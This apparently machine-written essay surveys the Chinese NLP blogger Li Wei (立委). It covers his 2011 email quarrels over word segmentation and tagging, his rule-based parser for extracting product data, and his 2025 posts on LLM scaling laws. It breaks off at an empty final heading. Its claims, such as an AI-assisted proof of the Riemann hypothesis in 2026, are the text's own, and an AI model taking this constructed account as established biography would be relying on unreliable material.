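# Li Wei (立委) and his Chinese-language blogs on language technology and AI

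## Where Li Wei publishes and who reads him

Li Wei (李维, pen name 立委) is a computational linguist who builds software that analyses human language. He has been blogging about that work for Chinese readers since at least 2011. His posts have appeared on ScienceNet (科学网), a Chinese science news site that hosts researchers' blogs, and on 52nlp, a Chinese group blog about language processing. He has also written on his own site, liweinlp.com, and on the WeChat channel 立委NLP频道.

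He writes as someone who builds systems for a living. In *Overview of Natural Language Processing (NLP)*, the text of a talk with a Chinese preface, Li (2012) called himself an old soldier and said he had spent a lifetime doing this work and thinking about it. He was then leading the development of a commercial system that searched social media and other text for what customers liked or disliked, and why. The transcript refers to him as a doctor but doesn't include his university or employer. The rest of his career is hard to trace by name because so many people share it. A page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Wei Li 0101*, covers a researcher at Peking University and lists more than 200 other people called Wei Li. One of them is listed with the affiliation NetBase Solutions, but nothing in the entry connects that person to the blog.

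### The terms of the trade

Natural language processing (NLP) is the building of computer systems that analyse or produce human language. The foreword to the introductory Chinese-language textbook *自然语言处理导论* (2023), by Zhang, Gui and Huang, describes a course that starts with words and moves through sentence structure and meaning to whole texts. Li's quarrels with other specialists in 2011 were mostly about the word level.

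The lowest level, word segmentation (切词) or tokenization, divides a run of characters into words. It is specific to languages like Chinese, which are written without spaces. A dictionary is often enough, as with 利率 ("interest rate"), a two-character word with its own entry, but not always. The four characters 研究生命 can be cut after the second, which gives "study life", or after the third, which gives "graduate student" followed by "fate". A program that cuts in the wrong place will misread whatever comes next.

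Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Parsing works out the grammatical structure of the sentence, such as who did what to whom. Li compared it to the sentence diagrams that children once drew in grammar school. In his example, "Apple launched iPhone 4s last month", his parser identifies Apple as the actor, "launch" as the action and the phone as the thing acted upon, and attaches "last month" as the time. A second program, the extractor, then performs information extraction. It looks for patterns in that structure and fills in a table for a product launch, with a column for each role. The parser's purpose is to support this extraction, which produces the table that customers pay for.

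There are two older ways to build such programs. In a rule-based system, specialists write the grammar and word lists by hand. A statistical system learns patterns from data, for instance by counting which words tend to occur together in a large collection of text. The two approaches can overlap in practice. Li's 2012 system ran on handwritten rules and lexicons, but his team also used machine learning to sort texts into classes. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, also learn from data. Engineers train them on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs reached the general public about a decade after the posts discussed below, so when Li and his friends argued in 2011 about the future of the field, they were choosing between rules and earlier statistical methods.

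### Four venues

Li's ScienceNet blog, number 362400, was active by December 2011. He posted polemics there, such as the three numbered posts of 28 and 29 December 2011 against what he called the myths (迷思) of Chinese language processing. He also posted pieces labelled 立委科普, roughly "Li Wei's popular science", and other people's emails.

Much of what is known about Li's readers comes from that last sort. Li had sent the three posts on myths to an old friend and senior colleague whom he identified only as G. By Li's account, G telephoned at once, furious, and the two went on arguing by email. Li, writing as 立委 (2011), trimmed the messages and published them, including the criticism, "to leave footprints for history". He ended his introduction with a proverb about insiders watching for the craft while outsiders watch the spectacle, and invited everyone to gather round. The emails are mostly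 in English, with Chinese terms and idioms where those came more readily, and Li left them that way.

52nlp also published the same exchange, along with other posts by Li under the account name liwei999. Among the posts that can be compared, each 52nlp copy ends with a citation address pointing to ScienceNet. ScienceNet was thus the place of record for these posts, while 52nlp brought them to readers who came specifically for language processing.

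The 2012 overview began as a talk that Li gave in English on 8 August. He explained in the preface that he often gave such overviews, sometimes to train new staff and sometimes for friends elsewhere in the industry, and that he treated them as casual chat, gone once he finished speaking. This time somebody recorded and transcribed the talk. Li cut the sensitive parts, added the Chinese preface and posted the result, which he described as more or less the white paper for his system. He apologised that the talk was rather dry and said that one from the year before, which nobody had written down, had gone much better and drawn a lot of laughter.

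A briefing on a company's product became a popular science article on ScienceNet, and then a post on 52nlp. Only the preface was new. The body stayed in English, which limited it to Chinese readers who could follow a technical talk in English. That was probably not much of an obstacle for researchers, but it's an odd choice for something described as "popular science".

The other two venues are liweinlp.com, which Li hosts himself, and a WeChat channel, which delivers posts to subscribers inside the messaging app that most people in China use daily. Their start dates and their relation to the ScienceNet blog are unverified, as is whether Li was still posting at any of the four venues in 2026.

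### Who was reading in 2011

The evidence about Li Wei's readers is a handful of comments and emails, all from December 2011. These show in some detail what a few readers were like, but they include no view counts and don't show how many people read him.

The best case concerns a young researcher identified only as M, who was about to start work on word segmentation. On 29 December 2011 G wrote to M and recommended a post of Li's as the view of an experienced practitioner. G warned that Li was negative about word segmentation, and said he agreed with Li that it was time to move on to parsing. He then told Li, jokingly, that he had recommended the blog "in place of my phd thesis". M read the posts and G's comments and replied the same day, partly agreeing. Li put this correspondence online too, and 52nlp carried it.

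The link in G's message goes to post 523458, the published quarrel between Li and G, which includes G's objections. A day earlier, G had told Li that the posts on myths would mislead most people, especially newcomers. He evidently still thought a newcomer should read Li, as long as the rebuttal was included. This is better evidence of respect than plain praise would be, since G knew the subject well and had just spent a day disagreeing with Li.

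Another reader commented under an earlier post on 52nlp, where Li had published an email exchange with an unnamed friend. Li had mentioned that the friend once had a paper in "THE CL" (the journal *Computational Linguistics*) and had nearly solved segmentation as a scientific problem. The commenter guessed that the friend was Jin Guo (Guo Jin in Chinese order) and the paper was *Critical Tokenization and its Properties*, and asked whether this was right. The friend's name remains unconfirmed, but anyone who can make such a guess has read the research literature and reads the blog closely. The discussion also covered how many groups in China and abroad were already working on Chinese, and how any multilingual project in the United States was bound to include it. Li answered comments there on 13 and 17 December 2011.

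G may well be the same friend. Both had long experience with segmentation and argued with Li by email in the same month, and the initial would fit Guo. But Li named neither, so this is only a reasonable guess.

This evidence shows that specialists read Li and took him seriously enough to argue, but it doesn't show that they were typical. Li selected and trimmed the emails he published, and they come from his friends or from people his friends had sent. Not all of them are flattering, which counts in his favour. The copies on 52nlp don't show independent interest in his work, because Li's own account posted them. It would be a stronger sign of influence if an editor elsewhere had decided to reprint him.

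### "Young people should suffer a little"

Some readers couldn't follow him. One commented 学习不了, roughly "I can't learn anything from this". Another wrote that reading him brought a lot of 鸭梨, literally "pears", an internet pun on the word for pressure. The unnamed friend quoted both remarks to Li in the email exchange that 52nlp published in December 2011, and used them to argue that Li should write differently.

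The friend called Li's post a good account of practical experience, and said it reminded him of an old political slogan about studying with problems in mind and learning first whatever one needs most urgently. But he complained that the advice rested on a "hidden preamble", because Li hadn't said that it held for a given type of application in a given domain. He thought a colleague would fill in that condition without noticing, while a student would take the advice as true in general or make nothing of it.

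Li's friend suggested that he write a series of more approachable posts, leading eventually to a book. He pointed to his own friend Wu Jun (吴军), who had a background in statistics and had done this successfully with 数学之美 ("The Beauty of Mathematics"), a series that approached language processing through mathematics. Li's friend thought Li had the ideas and the raw material and needed only to spend more time on the presentation. For example, Li had mentioned lexicalism (词汇主义), broadly the view that a language system should keep most of its knowledge in the entries for individual words. The friend wrote that this deserved its own article, with its history, its opponents and some worked examples.

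The friend quoted Li's own earlier defence of writing difficult posts. Li had written, with a smiley, that the posts held years of experience, so perhaps they shouldn't be too readable, and young people who wanted to learn ought to suffer a little. The friend replied that even a student who is quite willing to suffer doesn't know where to start suffering if he has never built a real system.

Li did not really answer this point. He replied that he had been fairly straightforward so far, and that any problem with readability came mainly from lack of time. He thought young people should be able to benefit, especially once they had worked on building a system themselves, but that was the condition his friend had just objected to. His explanation about time is more convincing. Li wrote that he was working on Chinese "day and night", felt some urgency about it, and believed his experience would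 let him build a much more powerful system than the existing ones. Rewriting blog posts for beginners must have seemed less urgent than that work.

Despite the smiley, he seems to have sincerely believed that a blog post could not spare anyone the work of learning the craft. When he published M's correspondence at the end of the month, he warned the young researcher not to let praise go to his head. Li split the word 门道 ("knack") into its two characters, "door" and "way". A clever person can find the door, he wrote, but knowing the way takes patience, years of repeated defeat, and luck.

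Still, what he wrote next looks somewhat like what his friend had asked for. About two weeks after the exchange, he published a numbered series of posts on myths, each covering one disputed claim. But the earlier problem remained. G told Li that he could see what Li was trying to say but most readers would not, and asked him to explain more and choose his examples carefully. Their argument showed that Li had been assuming a system with a parser at its core, while G had in mind search engines, which did not use parsers at the time. This was the kind of hidden preamble the friend had complained about earlier that month. This time Li defended himself by saying that he had overstated his case on purpose, because the myths had already misled young people so badly that they needed a strong correction.

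The popular science posts of 2012 come closer to the advice. In the preface to the overview, Li announced a companion piece, 《NLP 联络图》, a map of the field that would introduce NLP and its neighbours layer by layer from a bird's-eye view. He also linked to a post that explained the trade from an industry standpoint. A layered map suits readers who don't know where to start, but it is unclear whether the friend's criticism prompted it.

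AbeBooks, an online marketplace, lists a 228-page paperback on NLP from a seller in Nanjing. The Commercial Press published it in May 2020, and it is written as questions and answers. The description fits 《自然语言处理答问》 ("Questions and Answers on Natural Language Processing"), which may be by Li and Guo, but the listing includes neither a Chinese title nor an author, so the match is unconfirmed. If the two men did write it, and if Guo was the friend of 2011, the book appeared more than eight years after his suggestion and kept the form of their emails.

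## What Li Wei and other Chinese specialists argued about

### Was word segmentation finished?

The reader on 52nlp guessed that the friend who wanted Li to write a book was Guo Jin, and Li replied "yes". In praising Guo's work on segmentation, Li also claimed that little was left to do in that area, in theory or in practice.

Li went further than calling the problem solved and held that a system with a parser doesn't need segmentation as a separate step. In emails he published at the end of the month, he wrote that grouping characters into words is "by nature no different" from grouping words into phrases, so a parser can do both. When 起源 ("origin") follows the ambiguous characters 研究生命, one cut gives "study the origin of life", a verb with its object. The other gives "graduate student", "fate" and "origin", which don't make sense together. A program that keeps both cuts until it parses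 can use the grammar to choose between them, instead of partly guessing, as a program that cuts first has to.

Li also denied that the problem was peculiar to Chinese, a belief he counted as the first of his three "myths". "Interest rate" is two words in English, but a dictionary can list it as one unit, just as a Chinese dictionary lists 利率. Li thought a program should look up such fixed compounds in a lexicon in either language. Liu Qun (2002), a researcher at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had made a similar argument in a lecture for students, *汉语词法分析和句法分析技术综述*. Liu listed real differences, such as the lack of spaces between Chinese words and how little the words change form, but he saw no reason to build a separate system of analysis for Chinese.

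The best argument for continuing to work on segmentation is that no lexicon is complete. CKIP, a language processing group at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, says on its page *Word Segmentation* that unknown words make up 3% to 5% of the words in an article, but that most segmentation systems concentrated on ambiguity instead. Some unknown words are names. Li considered name recognition a solved, low-level problem and planned to use an off-the-shelf program and tolerate its mistakes. That is sensible for someone building a product, but it leaves the other unknown words to his lexicon.

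Later research suggests that Li was too quick to declare the subject finished. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2019) reviewed work on Chinese segmentation from 2007 to 2017 and found that researchers still had to trade off known words against unknown ones. They also found that neural networks had not shown a clear advantage over older learning methods on this task. Li may still have been right that effort would be more useful elsewhere.

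Other specialists were also unhappy with word segmentation as it stood, but wanted to change it rather than abandon it. Dong, Dong and Hao, in *Word Segmentation needs change* (2010), proposed that programs first separate the text into characters and collect all the information about each one, then build words through morphological processing. Zhongguo Li of Tsinghua University, in *Parsing the Internal Structure of Words* (2011), objected that earlier research had marked only word boundaries. Many Chinese characters work as productive prefixes or suffixes, so words have internal structure, which the paper proposed to parse. Both proposals blur the line between segmentation and parsing, as Li Wei wanted, but they add to the work done on words, which he wanted to reduce.

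### The quarrel over the "myths"

G was probably Guo, though Li never confirmed it. The newcomer M called G "Dr. G", and G's joke about his PhD thesis suggests that it was on segmentation, the subject M was starting on. If G was Guo, he was defending segmentation about two weeks after Li had credited him with finishing it off.

On the telephone G accused Li of rejecting Chinese language processing wholesale. In a more precise email on 28 December, he called the first two posts 标题党, roughly "clickbait", and said most of their supporting evidence was wrong. He started with Li's example of "People's Republic of China". G wrote that programs routinely pick out that name in English without a dictionary, using handwritten patterns that rely on the capital letters, the apostrophe and the preposition. Li kept his claim but gave up the example, replying that perhaps he should have avoided names and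 that "interest rate" would have been better.

G's next objection, a stronger one, was about search engines. He could well believe that Li did without segmentation, since a parser can do that work itself. But for a search engine like Baidu, he wrote, tokenization is "the end of text processing", so no parser runs afterwards to correct a segmentation error. Li agreed that this case differed from his own, but predicted that the big search companies would take up parsing, which was "only a time issue".

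They then turned to the second myth, that a program must tag parts of speech before it can parse. G thought Li was playing with words, and argued that a program that attaches both possible classes to a word has already tagged it. Li replied that tagging normally means using context to choose one class, whereas he was only copying information from a lexicon. G answered that other people merely go one step further and record that the first class is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. G had once written a rule-based parser that ran faster because it tried the more likely class first and went back for the other only if the sentence made no sense.

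Li partly conceded the point. He wrote that a parser can do a lot without tagging from context, but he had himself proposed a "step and a half" (一步半) approach, which allows some simple tagging for convenience. Li and G also disagreed about words like 学习 ("study"), which can look like a verb or a noun. G wanted a special class for them, similar to the English gerund. Li's working system treated 学习 only as a verb.

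If a sentence has ten such words and the errors are independent, G's figure of 90% means that the likeliest class will be right for all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A tagger that commits to one class for each word would therefore give the parser at least one mistake in most such sentences. G's parser avoided this because it could go back and change its choices. But keeping every possibility open also has a drawback, since ten words with two classes each allow 1,024 combinations. Li's objection is therefore a good one against taggers that never reconsider, but much weaker against the method G described.

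Statistical researchers had evidence both for tagging before parsing and for using parsing to improve tagging. In *Improving Chinese POS Tagging with Dependency Parsing*, Zhenghua Li, Che and Liu (2011) pointed out that taggers usually look only at nearby words, and that many Chinese ambiguities are hard to resolve without a wider context. They used parsing to improve the tagging, which reverses the usual order and supports Li Wei's doubts about it. But tagging first was evidently useful, even if it wasn't strictly necessary. In *中文词法分析与句法分析融合策略研究*, Mi, Xiong and Liu (2008) improved a parser by joining it to an existing program for segmentation and tagging. The combination reached an F1 score of 82.5%, the best result at the time, on the first version of the Penn Chinese Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. (F1 combines how much of the parser's output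 is correct with how much of the correct structure it finds.)

In *计算机句法结构分析需要什么样的词类知识*, Zhan Weidong (2013) approached the question as a linguist and thought that specialists expected too much of word classes. A parser needs to know in detail which words can combine with which, and a single label such as "noun" can't convey all of that. Zhan preferred to record the details as separate features of each word. This is close to Li's practice of taking features from a lexicon, and it suggests that choosing between one tag and two would not resolve much.

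The third myth was that Chinese processing could not advance far without a theoretical breakthrough in Chinese grammar. G thought this post was more to the point, though he called its message a superfluous truth that would hold anywhere. He agreed that the field might not need a new theory but said it needed a consistent working one. G wrote that Li clearly had one, built on head words and dependency (the links between a word and the words that depend on it), but that many readers didn't know it, let alone accept it. No school had yet succeeded on a large scale, so they would have to wait and see.

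Li alone edited this record and put his replies directly under G's points, so he has the last word almost everywhere. If G answered those replies, the record doesn't include the answers.

M may have understood the disagreement better than either Li or G. He wrote that segmenting, tagging and grouping words into short phrases are all ways of pruning the enormous number of possible parses, and that the designer can choose when to prune, though beginners assume a program should do these steps in order before parsing. On this he agreed with Li. He noted that many researchers had spent the previous five years on models that learn two of the steps together, and he found the attempts to combine segmentation and parsing promising. But he also agreed with G that the applications of the day used very shallow analysis, for which accurate segmentation and tagging were valuable in themselves. He compared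 the role of grammar to that of science in engineering, where theory sets the upper limit but engineers have a great deal of room below it.

Li replied to M on 30 December that he hadn't realised the posts made him look like an opponent of the step-by-step pipeline. He said he was "all for it" as a proven way to build a system in modules, but wanted to balance it with a principle of leaving ambiguity untouched until the system could deal with it. He admitted that this was not easy to explain.

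Li and G disagreed about less than the shouting suggested. G agreed with Li that research should shift to parsing, and Li agreed with G that a search engine without a parser was a separate matter. They disagreed about how early a program should choose between readings, and about whether to base advice to newcomers on the applications that existed or the ones Li expected.

### From a sentence to a table

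Li had been assuming a system like the one he described in his 2012 talk, whose parser works through a sentence in a series of passes, from shallow to deep. He compared its formalism to an extended form of cascaded finite-state rules, in which each pass applies patterns to the output of the previous one. In "Apple launched iPhone 4s last month", an early pass might group "iPhone 4s" and "last month" into phrases, and a later one would attach both to "launched".

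The parse is a tree with the action at the top and the other phrases below it. The extractor searches the tree for a particular pattern, a step Li called sub-tree matching. A rule for product launches could look for the verb "launch" with a company as its logical subject and a product as its logical object. When the rule finds a match, it copies the phrases into a table that Li called a frame. The column names below are illustrative.

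| Role in the parse | Words in the sentence | Place in the launch table |
|---|---|---|
| Logical subject (actor) | Apple | Company |
| Action | launch | Type of event |
| Logical object (undergoer) | iPhone 4s | Product |
| Adverbial | last month | Time |

The word "logical" matters because in "iPhone 4s was launched by Apple last month", the phone comes first, but Apple still does the launching. If the parser gets that right, the same extraction rule covers both sentences. A program that matched the words in order would need a second rule for the passive, and more for every other phrasing.

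The division also suited the business. Product managers decided what customers wanted to know and helped define the columns, and Li's team then wrote extraction rules and word lists against a set of sample texts. A new product would need a new table but could use the same parser. But the extractor depends on the parse, so if the parser misidentifies the subject, the wrong company ends up in the table.

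### Rules against data

Li's best argument for this design was that it could show why people liked or disliked a product. He said competitors who claimed to analyse sentiment mostly used standard classification and clustering methods to sort comments into positive and negative. His system was supposed to give reasons a company could act on, for example that people loved the online speed of the iPhone 4s but were annoyed that it didn't support Flash.

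Handwritten rules also let a specialist target a single error. Asked about sarcasm, Li gave the example "Thank you for hurting my feelings". When his system found thanks combined with a harmful act, it did not count the thanks as praise. He admitted that sarcasm in general was still very hard. He gave no accuracy figures, so his comparison with competitors rests on his word.

The case for learning from data begins with coverage, the share of sentences a grammar can handle. *Methods and Techniques of Processing*, a survey chapter from the late 1990s, estimated that a commercial-quality translation grammar took about two person-years to build and had 500 to 800 rules, which covered roughly 80% of arbitrary sentences. Systems that learned their grammar trained for a few months with human guidance and produced 2,000 to 25,000 rules, which were less elegant but covered over 90%. The chapter nevertheless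 warned against concluding that statistical methods had won, because the learning systems still needed some human knowledge of grammatical categories.

Michael Collins wrote one of the learned parsers it cited. Wu Jun (2006), the Google researcher whose popular series Guo had held up to Li as a model, wrote in that series that Collins's parser had long been the best in the world. Wu admired its mathematics, but when he got the source code from Collins and tried to adapt it to his own needs, he found so many details in it that he could hardly improve it. Li's customers were paying partly for a system that other people could easily change, and learning from data didn't guarantee that.

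By 2011 statistical methods dominated research. Kenneth Church, who had helped start the shift to them, complained in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that "there is no longer much room for anything else". He cited an analysis of 16,500 papers that dated the change to 1988. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the trend the same year for counting "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that engineering success is not the measure of science, but that the two develop together. Chomsky's objection was of little use to Li, who was selling a product. Li and G both judged methods by whether they worked in real systems, and by that standard a learned system is preferable to a rule-based one if it works better.

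Not all Chinese researchers chose between rules and statistics. In *统计和规则相结合的汉语组块分析* (2002), Li Sujian, Liu Qun and Bai Shuo combined the two to group Chinese words into short phrases, and made 7% fewer errors than with rules alone. Bai Shuo (白硕) and the writer Nick (尼克) may each have later discussed parsing with Li Wei in public, but neither discussion is confirmed. Among the people Li Wei argued with in 2011, only Guo and G clearly appear more than once, and they may be the same person. Li Wei also tried to draw in others. When a reader told him that many groups were making good progress on Chinese, he asked which systems people were actually using and what difficulties had come up in practice.

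Neural networks then overtook the statistical methods of 2011 as well. *A (Computational) Linguistic Farce in Three Acts* (2017), a blog essay on the history of the field, describes a "rout" that began with language modelling and spread to machine translation. The essay attributes this largely to the networks' ability to generalise about usage and meaning much better than methods that counted word sequences.

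Coverage was still the main obstacle for the symbolic approach. Zhan (2024), in *语言学研究融入 AI 的三种方式*, wrote that this approach had found no good answer to where a machine's knowledge should come from. The knowledge that linguists could supply by hand was too limited for real situations, while a neural network needed no grammatical categories in advance. This weakens the case for G's tagger as much as for Li's parser. Applications did move beyond the shallow analysis of 2011, as Li had predicted, but by a method that neither man had mentioned in the emails.

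Linguistic knowledge still has some value. In *从范式嬗变看语言学与人工智能的融合路径*, Zhan (2026) judged that large models still fell short of native speakers on deeper regularities that the surface patterns of text don't fully express. He suggested that linguists turn what they know into training data. Zhang, Hou, Gong and colleagues (2025), including Zhenghua Li of the 2011 tagging paper, noted recent studies in which large language models had trouble with syntactic parsing despite their success on other language tasks. These results probably count against Li Wei, because if a model can do the useful work while parsing badly, an explicit parse was not the foundation he took it to be.

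It is unknown whether Li conceded any of this before ChatGPT appeared. In his latest confirmed statement from that period, at the 2012 talk, he said that his own technology "just works."

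## How he presents frontier AI debates in Chinese

In early 2025 Li published two posts about large language models on Tencent Cloud, the Chinese company Tencent's site for developers. 立委 (2025), *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?*, came out on 14 February, and 立委 (2025), *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models*, on 3 March. He did not mention his old parser in either post or say whether neural networks had changed his mind about rules. No other post of his on the subject from 2023 to 2026 is confirmed, so these two are a small sample of how he explains it.

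Both posts are in English, like the body of his 2012 talk. At the end of the March post, Li linked to 大模型三阶段的 scaling laws 接力赛 ("The relay race of scaling laws in the three stages of large models"), which is evidently the Chinese version. It isn't clear which he wrote first, and the Chinese wording may differ from the English discussed here.

In each post, Li took a claim or a product that specialists were discussing, reported what his friends thought of it and then argued for his own view. Neither post is a translation of somebody else's work, and Li didn't say in either that an AI system had helped him write or translate it.

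### The discussion that Li joined

A scaling law is a pattern researchers found by measurement. As engineers give a model more text, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), its errors in predicting the next word fall along a smooth curve. The usual formula is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in resources cuts the error by about the same percentage. The gains shrink, but the formula has no point where they stop. An S-curve, by contrast, starts slowly, climbs steeply and then levels off.

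In February, Li started from an article by his friend Zhang Junlin (张俊林) about what DeepSeek R1 meant for the future of scaling. R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Li reproduced a summary by "Professor Bai" of the discussion the article had started among their colleagues, instead of retelling the article itself. Professor Bai may be Bai Shuo, who helped combine rules with statistics for Chinese phrases in 2002, but Li left out his first name.

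Bai thought that growth had to come in successive S-curves, because some kinds of knowledge are much denser in text than others. Every sentence is an example of grammar, so models pick up language first. Common sense is sparser and takes more computing power to extract, which produces a second curve. Explicit logical reasoning is sparser still. Bai considered it inefficient to keep extracting it from ordinary text, and preferred to train models on synthetic data with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

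A "Dr. Lu" complained that people were using "scaling law" for too many things, and pointed out that S-curves usually describe successive technologies, each taking over when the last reaches its limit. Li kept the S-curves, but the complaint was fair. A power law for prediction errors and an S-curve for the useful life of a technique are different claims, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

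### Compression and the cat

Li tried to explain why models keep improving when engineers feed them trillions of words, even if a collection of text gets more repetitive as it grows. He argued that a language model is not a database, because training compresses the knowledge behind the text rather than the text itself.

Prediction and compression are closely linked, because better predictions make smaller files. A program that gives the next word a probability p can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, so a word rated at one in two takes one bit and a word rated at one in 1,024 takes ten. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a talk at Berkeley on this link, using it to explain why a model can learn from unlabelled data. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarized the core idea as good compressors can become good predictors.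 Li didn't mention Sutskever in his passage on compression, and it is unconfirmed whether he ever wrote about the talk.

Li added an argument from linguistics. He listed some of what a reader needs to know to understand the sentence "cat chases mouse", including how the two species are related, how predators behave, how the animals move, and which of them is the actor and which the "patient", the one acted upon. His 2012 parser assigned these last two roles to Apple and the iPhone. Li argued that a sentence is a single line of words but the knowledge behind it has many dimensions, and that flattening this knowledge into lines produces an explosion of combinations.

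If there were 100 animals and 50 verbs, there would be 500,000 possible three-word sentences of this type (100 × 50 × 100), but a model would only have to learn the properties of 150 words. A database would need to store the sentences, while a model that has learned the properties can judge sentences that weren't in its training data. Each new combination in that data helps the model learn the properties more precisely.

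This is a good explanation of why more text can keep helping even when much of it looks redundant. But it doesn't show how much the extra text will help or for how long, and Li offered no measurements, so Bai could accept it and still expect the curve to flatten.

### Two curves or three

Zhang had observed that since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, specialists had recognised two scaling laws beyond the one for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. One was for post-training, in which engineers use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, and the other was for test-time compute, the computing power a finished model uses to answer. Li doubted that test-time compute deserved its own scaling law.

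Li argued that users could switch on R1's "deepthink" mode but couldn't get a better answer by asking for more thinking time. R1 might use several times as much computation as V3, the model it was built on, but only because of patterns it learned in training. Li contrasted it with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. Like any language model, R1 generates one chain from left to right, and Li called the result an "illusion of slow thinking". He concluded that post-training and test-time compute probably share a single curve.

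The contrast with AlphaGo is overstated. A model that writes from left to right can still try one approach, find a contradiction in what it has written and try another. That is a kind of search, even if the user cannot control how long it lasts.

In Chiao's Chinese translation of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers credited o1 with introducing test-time scaling through longer chains of thought, with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science, but they called effective test-time scaling an open problem. The disagreement between Zhang and Li was therefore partly over words. If answers improve as chains get longer, one can plot a curve, but Li reserved the term "scaling law" for something that people can deliberately increase.

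A method called best-of-N could already turn it up by sampling N answers from the same finished model and keeping the best one. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a checker that can recognise a correct answer can then select it, without further training. Real attempts are less independent than this, and many questions have no reliable checker. Still, the number of attempts can vary while the model stays the same, so the two curves can diverge.

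Li's practical objection was that a longer chain of thought delays every answer, and users have limited patience, whereas pre-training can take months without slowing down any answer later. Engineers have since found a way to avoid much of this delay. Teaching slides from City University of Hong Kong (2026) describe systems that answer at once by default and allocate more computation to harder tasks, using techniques such as best-of-N and tree search. Reasoning models also came into general use despite the delay. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, models at the start of 2025 reasoned step by step only when a user prompted them to, but most new models later did so routinely.

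Li considered the best case against him, imagining that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "might argue" that a week of computation would be a bargain if it solved a problem that would take human teams decades, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He didn't quote either man or cite anything they had written. He replied that nobody had come close to showing that language models could solve such problems, and that even if they could, extreme cases wouldn't establish a general scaling law.

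The first part of that reply was reasonable in February 2025, but it stopped being so in November 2026, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI. The second part is still logically valid, since one result can't establish a curve, but it matters less now because people will accept a proof even if it is an extreme case.

### "Will end" and "has ended"

The March post opens with a "Mr. Huang" in front of a picture of three S-curves. Li gave only the surname, but this is probably Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Li described the curves as a relay race and compared the effort to the Chinese fable of the old man who moved mountains. In the fable, the old man starts digging and expects his descendants to finish the job.

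Li cited Sutskever to explain why the race had reached its second runner. Sutskever spoke at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in Vancouver in December 2024. *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, a Chinese web page with the transcript and slides, quotes him as saying "Pre-training as we know it will end". Li told his readers that, following Sutskever's claim, there was a "community consensus" that the era of pre-training "has ended".

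Li presented Sutskever's prediction about pre-training as something that had already happened, and as the agreed view of the whole field rather than one researcher's forecast. He also dropped the phrase "as we know it", which had left room for pre-training to continue in another form. He was somewhat more careful in the next sentence, where he wrote that the scaling laws for pre-training "appear to have plateaued". But a reader who knew the talk only from Li would still think Sutskever had said that pre-training was over.

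Li also left out Sutskever's predictions about superintelligence, which took up much of the rest of the talk. Sutskever expected systems that act as agents, reason, understand and are aware of themselves, and he warned that they would be extremely unpredictable. The omission was reasonable in a short post, since Li needed only the part about pre-training for his story about the relay, but his readers missed the most unsettling part of the talk.

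Sutskever later dated the "age of scaling" less precisely than Li had. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he placed it between 2020 and 2025, give or take a few years, and expected another age of research from 2026. Li had reached a similar conclusion in February, when he wrote that the next phase might require entirely new growth curves.

Huang disagreed with Sutskever altogether. *Jensen Huang's outrageous statement* (Jay, 2026), written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that he said pre-training was far from its peak and brought up synthetic data. Synthetic data addresses the usual reason for expecting pre-training to end, which is that the supply of human-written text is limited. Huang sells the chips that pre-training runs on, so he is hardly a neutral judge. But if he is Li's "Mr. Huang", the relay was Li's own reading of the picture,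 because the first runner in a relay stops and Huang said pre-training had further to go.

Jay, like Li, was bringing a foreign interview to Chinese readers, but he presented it much more sensationally. In the headline, Huang declares that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most of what people can do, has already arrived. G had accused Li of writing clickbait in 2011, but Li's 2025 writing is restrained compared with Jay's headline.

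### Ten minutes of deep research

Li's assessment changed a good deal in the 17 days between his two posts, and he explained only half of the change. In February he wrote that pre-training had shown "considerable sustainability" and that scaling through reasoning might soon run into practical limits. In March he wrote that pre-training had apparently levelled off, while reasoning had "just begun".

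Li based the half he explained on his use of OpenAI's deep research feature. He had told Zhang that he hadn't seen any real test-time scaling, because the model itself determined how long it would work, and Zhang had agreed that this was true for now. Li then spent a few days with deep research. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model, an ordinary question took a minute or two. When he also pressed the deep research button, it could take up to ten minutes. Li called this a "precursor" of test-time scaling.

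His step-by-step explanation of the feature is the clearest teaching in either post. The program breaks down the user's request and asks five or six simple questions about sources, breadth and depth. It then searches for material, works through each source according to the agreed plan and combines the results into a report. Li described it as an agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, and stressed that it changes how the model works with the user but not the model itself.

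His trial was weak evidence for a scaling law, though. The longer run had not only more time but also search results and the user's answers to its questions, so any improvement could have come from those. Li mentioned this extra material himself, but as a reason the work took longer. He gave no examples of the two kinds of output, and because the button had only two settings, the trial could provide at most two data points. He had found a useful product and some reason to take Zhang's third curve more seriously.

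Li was still right to change his mind, as his March forecast was better than his February one. In March he imagined models spending hours or even days on projects that would take human researchers months or years, or that humans couldn't complete at all. He set no date, and made the forecast conditional on test-time scaling not hitting a bottleneck soon. By the end of 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had settled a question open for over 160 years.

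In March 2025, Li gives Zhang's side only one sentence, in which Zhang agrees with him. When Li published the quarrel with G in 2011, he let readers see G's objections in G's own words. By Li's own account, Zhang was among the first people in China to argue for three curves, and he may well have had more to say about why the third would eventually appear. Li linked to Zhang's article at the end of both posts.

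### Understanding, general AI and risk

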